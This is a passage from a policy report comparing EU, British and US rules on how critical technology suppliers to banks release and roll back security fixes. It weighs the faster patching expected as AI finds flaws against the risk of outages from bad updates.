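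Each company on the list gets a Lead Overseer from one of the three agencies. Under Article 35 of DORA, the overseer can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and issue recommendations. The article explicitly allows recommendations on the rollout of patches and updates, so an overseer could already advise a cloud company to release security fixes in stages or test its rollbacks.

The company has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can announce publicly that an explanation was inadequate. The company can be fined only for refusing to provide information, submit to an inspection or report on what it has done. Fines can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A company with sales of €100 billion a year would pay at most about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in all.

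National regulators have a stronger sanction, which is to order financial firms, as a last resort, to suspend or end their use of a supplier that ignores a serious risk. The threat is credible against a small supplier but less credible against a cloud company that runs systems for hundreds of banks, because carrying it out would disrupt many banks at once, which the Act exists to prevent.

The European Supervisory Authorities have begun asking relevant critical providers how they manage the new risks from AI, according to the agencies' statement of 31 July, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). The answers shaped the oversight plan for 2027, when the agencies expect their examinations to cover these threats.

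### The British regime

Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply only to suppliers designated by the Treasury, which can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury made no designations that took effect in the first 18 months. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four suppliers to come under the rules, on 13 July 2026, as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four were already on the EU list.

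More designations may follow, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes the Treasury as intending to cover "only a small number" of providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has welcomed the first four designations but said the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

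The British rules are more specific than DORA about changes to a supplier's service. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical Third Parties sourcebook* (2025) requires a provider, before making any change to a service on which the financial system depends, to ensure that the change is "appropriately risk-assessed, recorded, tested, verified and approved". The provider must also make the change in a way that appropriately minimises the risk of an incident. The rule sets no separate process for emergency changes or changes to settings, so it covers a new list of blocked addresses as well as new code.

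Under guidance from the Bank of England (2024) and its fellow regulators, the timetable for a change "should not incentivise undue risk-taking or rushed decision-making". Before starting, the provider should plan what to do if the change causes an incident, which may include rolling it back. It should monitor the change for an appropriate period afterwards and, when reviewing it, consider whether it needs to tell the firms that use the service.

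Compliance depends heavily on how "appropriately" is interpreted. CrowdStrike is not under this regime, but if it had been in July 2024, it could have argued that it complied because it had tested the type of file in March and run the new one through its validator. The regulators could have replied that sending an untried file to every customer at once does not minimise risk. The rule does not specify how many machines should receive an update first, or how long to wait before sending it to the rest.

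A designated provider must send the regulators and the affected firms an initial report of any serious incident, updates as the situation changes, and a final report. Under the Bank of England's guidance, providers should also warn of events that are about to become serious. The duties on handling incidents drew more comments than any other part of the proposals, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties*, and the regulators changed parts of their guidance in response.

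The rules published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (2024), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, also require providers to run scenario tests, exercise their plans for handling incidents, and complete a self-assessment. Each provider must map the people, technology and outside suppliers behind its critical services within 12 months of designation, which means by July 2027 for the first four. That map should show single points of failure, such as an open-source library or an AI model used in several products. The guidance suggests testing for the loss or insolvency of a key supplier. A bad update that reaches every customer at once would be a natural scenario to add.

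Unlike EU regulators, British regulators cannot fine a provider under their regime, but they can publicly censure it and restrict or ban its sale of services to financial firms. A ban has the same weakness as the EU's last resort. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms, and that the British and EU regulators have signed an agreement to share information.

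### American examiners without a list

The United States has no equivalent list, but its regulators have older powers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when an outside company does certain work for a bank, federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it itself. This work includes posting deposits, preparing statements, bookkeeping and "similar functions". The Act clearly covers a company that keeps a bank's accounts, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that supplies security software for the bank's laptops.

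Since 2022, banks have had to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. Their service providers have also had to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a disruption likely to last four hours or more. When the regulators adopted the rule, they listed a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as an example of an incident banks must report, so the rule can cover a bad fix even when there is no attack.

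US examiners can look at a provider's work, but the US has no published criteria for deciding which suppliers the whole financial system depends on, and no equivalent of the British rule that applies directly to how a supplier changes its service. Credit unions, which serve many millions of Americans, are less well covered than banks because their federal regulator lost its authority over their suppliers when a temporary law expired in 2001. Government auditors have repeatedly asked Congress to restore that authority.

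American regulators were also slower to respond to AI. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported at the end of May that they had set no formal expectations about its effect on cyber risk. By September, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI (systems that act on their own) from their guidance, while state attorneys general were pressing Congress to do the opposite. Some large American banks face stricter demands abroad. *ECB tells banks* reports that a European Central Bank order covers the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

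### The official push for speed

That order followed a series of warnings in the spring. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), in which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued that AI was exposing flaws that software makers had put off repairing for years. Computer Weekly reports that he expected a "forced correction" across open-source, commercial and cloud software. The centre advises organisations to "update by default", according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. It recommends turning on automatic updates where possible and using hot patching, which repairs a running program without a restart. Organisations that lack staff are advised to start with systems at the edge of their networks.

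The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, called them to a meeting about AI and cyber risk in late May. Its board member Frank Elderson had told the *Financial Times* that problems the ECB had raised for years now "need to be dealt with faster", according to Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026). The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reports his reasoning that AI can work out within minutes what a patch repairs, so banks and their contractors can no longer leave even minor flaws for a long update cycle. Elderson added that lacking access to Mythos was no excuse for waiting.

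In July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the chair of the ECB's supervisory board to banks' chief executives, asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to cover faster patching "at scale", better monitoring, and checks on suppliers. The letter gives priority to internet-facing systems. It also tells banks to check that they have enough staff and money for more frequent patching and whether their suppliers are ready for it.

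The letter is more selective about which flaws to patch than Elderson's remark about minor flaws. The evidence favours being selective, because attackers use only a tiny fraction of flaws and each extra update could break something. But many of the flaws they do use lack a high-risk rating, which gives Elderson's remark some support.

CISA's June directive sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix security flaws. It replaced two older orders. One gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones, and the other usually allowed two weeks for flaws that attackers were already using. The new directive shortens the deadline to three days in the worst cases and lets agencies postpone many other fixes. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days from 10 June, to meet the new timelines. FedRAMP set the same date for cloud companies that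 sell to the government.

CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be common and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CISA allows some flexibility. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, says agencies should contact CISA if a particular patch would cause severe difficulty.

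The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on the makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU, rather than on users. It becomes fully applicable in December 2027. Makers will have to repair flaws without delay and issue security fixes free of charge and, where feasible, separately from new features. By default, products should install security updates automatically where appropriate, and let users opt out or postpone. The duty to report flaws that attackers are using starts earlier, on 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.

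Separating fixes from features should also reduce breakage, since a customer could install the small repair without the large upgrade. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, says that automatic updates are not required where users would not reasonably expect them, such as in professional networks where an update could interfere with operations. The lawmakers therefore saw the danger of breakage, but they left the timing to the customer and did not address how a maker should release a fix.

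### Whether the rules conflict

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the whole EU financial system. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says that a flood of critical patches may force institutions to choose between staying exposed and risking outages by cutting tests. The Board doesn't say which to choose. It asks authorities to coordinate and to set their expectations so that operational failures do not spread into wider instability.

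The rules are compatible on paper, because "without delay" in the Cyber Resilience Act does not mean within the hour. A provider that tests a fix for a day and then releases it over two days could satisfy both that Act and the British rule on changes. The rules conflict mostly over staff and time, when the engineers who would test one fix are already installing the next.

Deadlines for users can also undermine a vendor's staged release. Suppose the maker of the banks' file-transfer server releases its fix evenly over 2.2 days, the best length in the model's main example, and customers must install it within three days of the start of the release. The last customer to receive the fix has about 19 hours to test and install it. Customers under a deadline will reasonably ask to go first, so the vendor's early group will consist of those in the greatest hurry, who may not be representative of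 the rest.

The table sets out what each text asks for when a supplier or a financial firm installs a change.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Staged release | Rollback | Notice to customers before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British critical third party rules and guidance | Four cloud companies | Not mentioned | Provider should plan for failure, possibly by rollback | Provider should consider it |
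| DORA's technical standards | Financial firms | Not required | Firms need procedures for stopping or recovering from a failed change | Not required |
| European Supervisory Authorities' July statement | Nobody: it gives examples | Suggests considering a "deployment schedule" | Suggested | Not mentioned |
| Buch's letter for the ECB | Large euro-area banks | Not mentioned | General recovery plans, not specific to patches | Not mentioned |
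| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products sold in the EU | Not required | Not required | Makers tell users that an update is available and let them postpone it |

None of these texts requires a supplier to release a fix in stages, prove beforehand that it can reverse the fix, or warn customers before an emergency update. The joint guide from CISA and its partners only recommends staged release. Microsoft's contract terms for security companies in its partner programme are stricter than the public rules on this point, because they require gradual release.

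The most important omission is a rollback test. In the model of rollout length, a rollback that cut the harm from a broken server by 90% helped more than the best staged rollout without a rollback. The British guidance only asks providers to plan for a failed change. Azure Front Door had such a plan in October 2025, but the faulty settings had already overwritten the saved copy the plan relied on.

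Warning customers before an emergency fix is harder to require because it also warns attackers. As a compromise, PHP's maintainers announced their October 2026 upgrade the evening before releasing it, which gave operators time to assemble staff or take their sites offline. A rule could require suppliers to give similar notice of when a fix will arrive and which product needs it, without revealing the flaw's details.

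Official advice can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In a joint statement, the European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms investigate automatic patching for high-risk systems and aim to extend it to disaster-recovery and backup systems. This protects well against attackers, who look for forgotten standby machines, but it could send a bad fix to the main and standby systems together. The statement also says that backups should not face the same risks as primary systems. A bank can follow both suggestions by updating the standby a day or two later, and the statement would be more useful if it included this option.

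Some guidance assumes that bad fixes are rare. The Australian Signals Directorate (2011), Australia's cyber security authority, says that patching a flaw under attack "far outweighs" the unlikely need to roll back, and that smaller organisations might skip testing and rely on rollback. In the model, too, patching quickly is better when attackers are already using the flaw. The advice is weaker when a bad fix leaves machines unable to start, because there may be no running system from which to roll back. It also treats each organisation separately, though a thousand small firms that skip the same test will all install the same bad fix.

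### Fixes written by AI

None of these rules treats an AI-written fix differently from a human one. The British rule applies to "any change". The European Supervisory Authorities describe the EU's framework as technology-neutral, and under the Cyber Resilience Act a manufacturer is responsible for its product regardless of who or what wrote the code. In her letter, Buch asks for human oversight of AI tools that look for flaws or defend networks, but she doesn't discuss AI that writes fixes.

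There is a good case for rules that apply regardless of who wrote the code. A special rule for AI-written code would do nothing about the bad patches that people write, and it would be hard to enforce because programmers often mix a model's suggestions with their own work. But under a fully neutral rule, a provider could have one copy of a model write a fix and another copy verify and approve it, and still record every step that the British rule requires. Models tend to miss the same mistakes, so the second copy's check would add much less protection than it appeared to. Regulators could close this gap without mentioning who wrote the code, by asking that whoever or whatever checks a change be independent of its author.

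### Arguments for and against stronger oversight

Supporters of oversight argue that no single bank can manage this risk. A bank can't see how Microsoft tests an update, and it can't choose which customers get it first. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that one breakdown at a supplier shared by thousands of firms "can reverberate across the financial system". An outage in October 2025 had shown how many British financial firms depend on the same cloud infrastructure, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Bank of England's financial policy committee said in July 2026 that advances in AI made it more important to put the regime into operation.

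Overseers could also obtain evidence that outsiders lack, such as how many bad updates a provider caught on its first group of machines, how many machines each bad update reached and how long a rollback took in the provider's last test. Banks could not compel a provider to disclose this. If overseers published the totals without the technical details, customers could compare suppliers, which would reward the careful ones.

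The companies covered by the British framework have mostly responded politely. Google Cloud, for instance, said that "with effective implementation" it could improve resilience and trust. During the consultation, four respondents complained that the supply-chain rules were disproportionate, and the regulators narrowed the detailed duties to a provider's most important suppliers. That reduced the work involved, but an open-source library that nobody has marked as important can now go unnoticed until it fails.

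*Frontier AI* (2026), a letter from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, asked the ECB to press critical providers to improve. It also asked for delays to inspections and security tests of banks, which take up the specialists needed for patching. The ECB granted part of this by moving its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and agreed to consider other changes case by case.

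AFME also asked supervisors to tolerate more downtime while banks patch. This is reasonable, because a bank that fears punishment for a two-hour outage may leave a dangerous flaw unpatched. But AFME wanted supervisors to tell banks this privately, in case a public announcement damaged confidence. Customers would then face more interruptions without knowing that the authorities had agreed to them, and outsiders could not judge whether the extra downtime was justified.

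The two sides disagree more sharply about disclosure. AFME argues that a firm should be able to repair a flaw before telling anyone about it, including a regulator, and that the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to notify customers should be removed. Early reports do create a store of information about unrepaired flaws that attackers would like to steal. But customers need to know about a flaw to switch off the exposed service while they wait for a repair, as hundreds of organisations did during the PHP emergency.

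Stronger oversight also has limits. Designated companies are among the most experienced at staged releases, and an inspector who visits once a year is unlikely to find a fault that the company's own engineers missed. Microsoft had been under the British regime for four months when its gateways failed in November 2026. The change responsible had passed its load tests and run without trouble since July, so it might well have satisfied a rule requiring testing and approval. A stricter rule on load tests might have caught the fault, but no regulator could have known in advance to ask about processor cores.

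Designation may also encourage concentration if banks treat it as a seal of approval and move more work to designated companies. The FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation and that firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. The list also leaves out smaller vendors whose software runs on every machine, though they can do as much harm in a morning as a cloud company.

### After the autumn outages

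Governments reacted to the PHP emergency mainly by asking for faster action. Within a week of the fixes, CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with the flaws. In the few weeks since the November outages, no regulator seems to have changed its rules on testing or releasing updates because of them. Most of the steps now under way began before the outages.

The ECB is one example. Its banks' action plans were due ten days after the PHP fixes came out, and it intends to compare the plans and send the banks its conclusions. On 20 November, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three quarters had received poor scores. Such banks have a lot to patch and may not be good at testing what they install. While comparing the plans, the ECB could conveniently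 ask how each bank would undo a bad fix, which it did not ask directly in its July letter.
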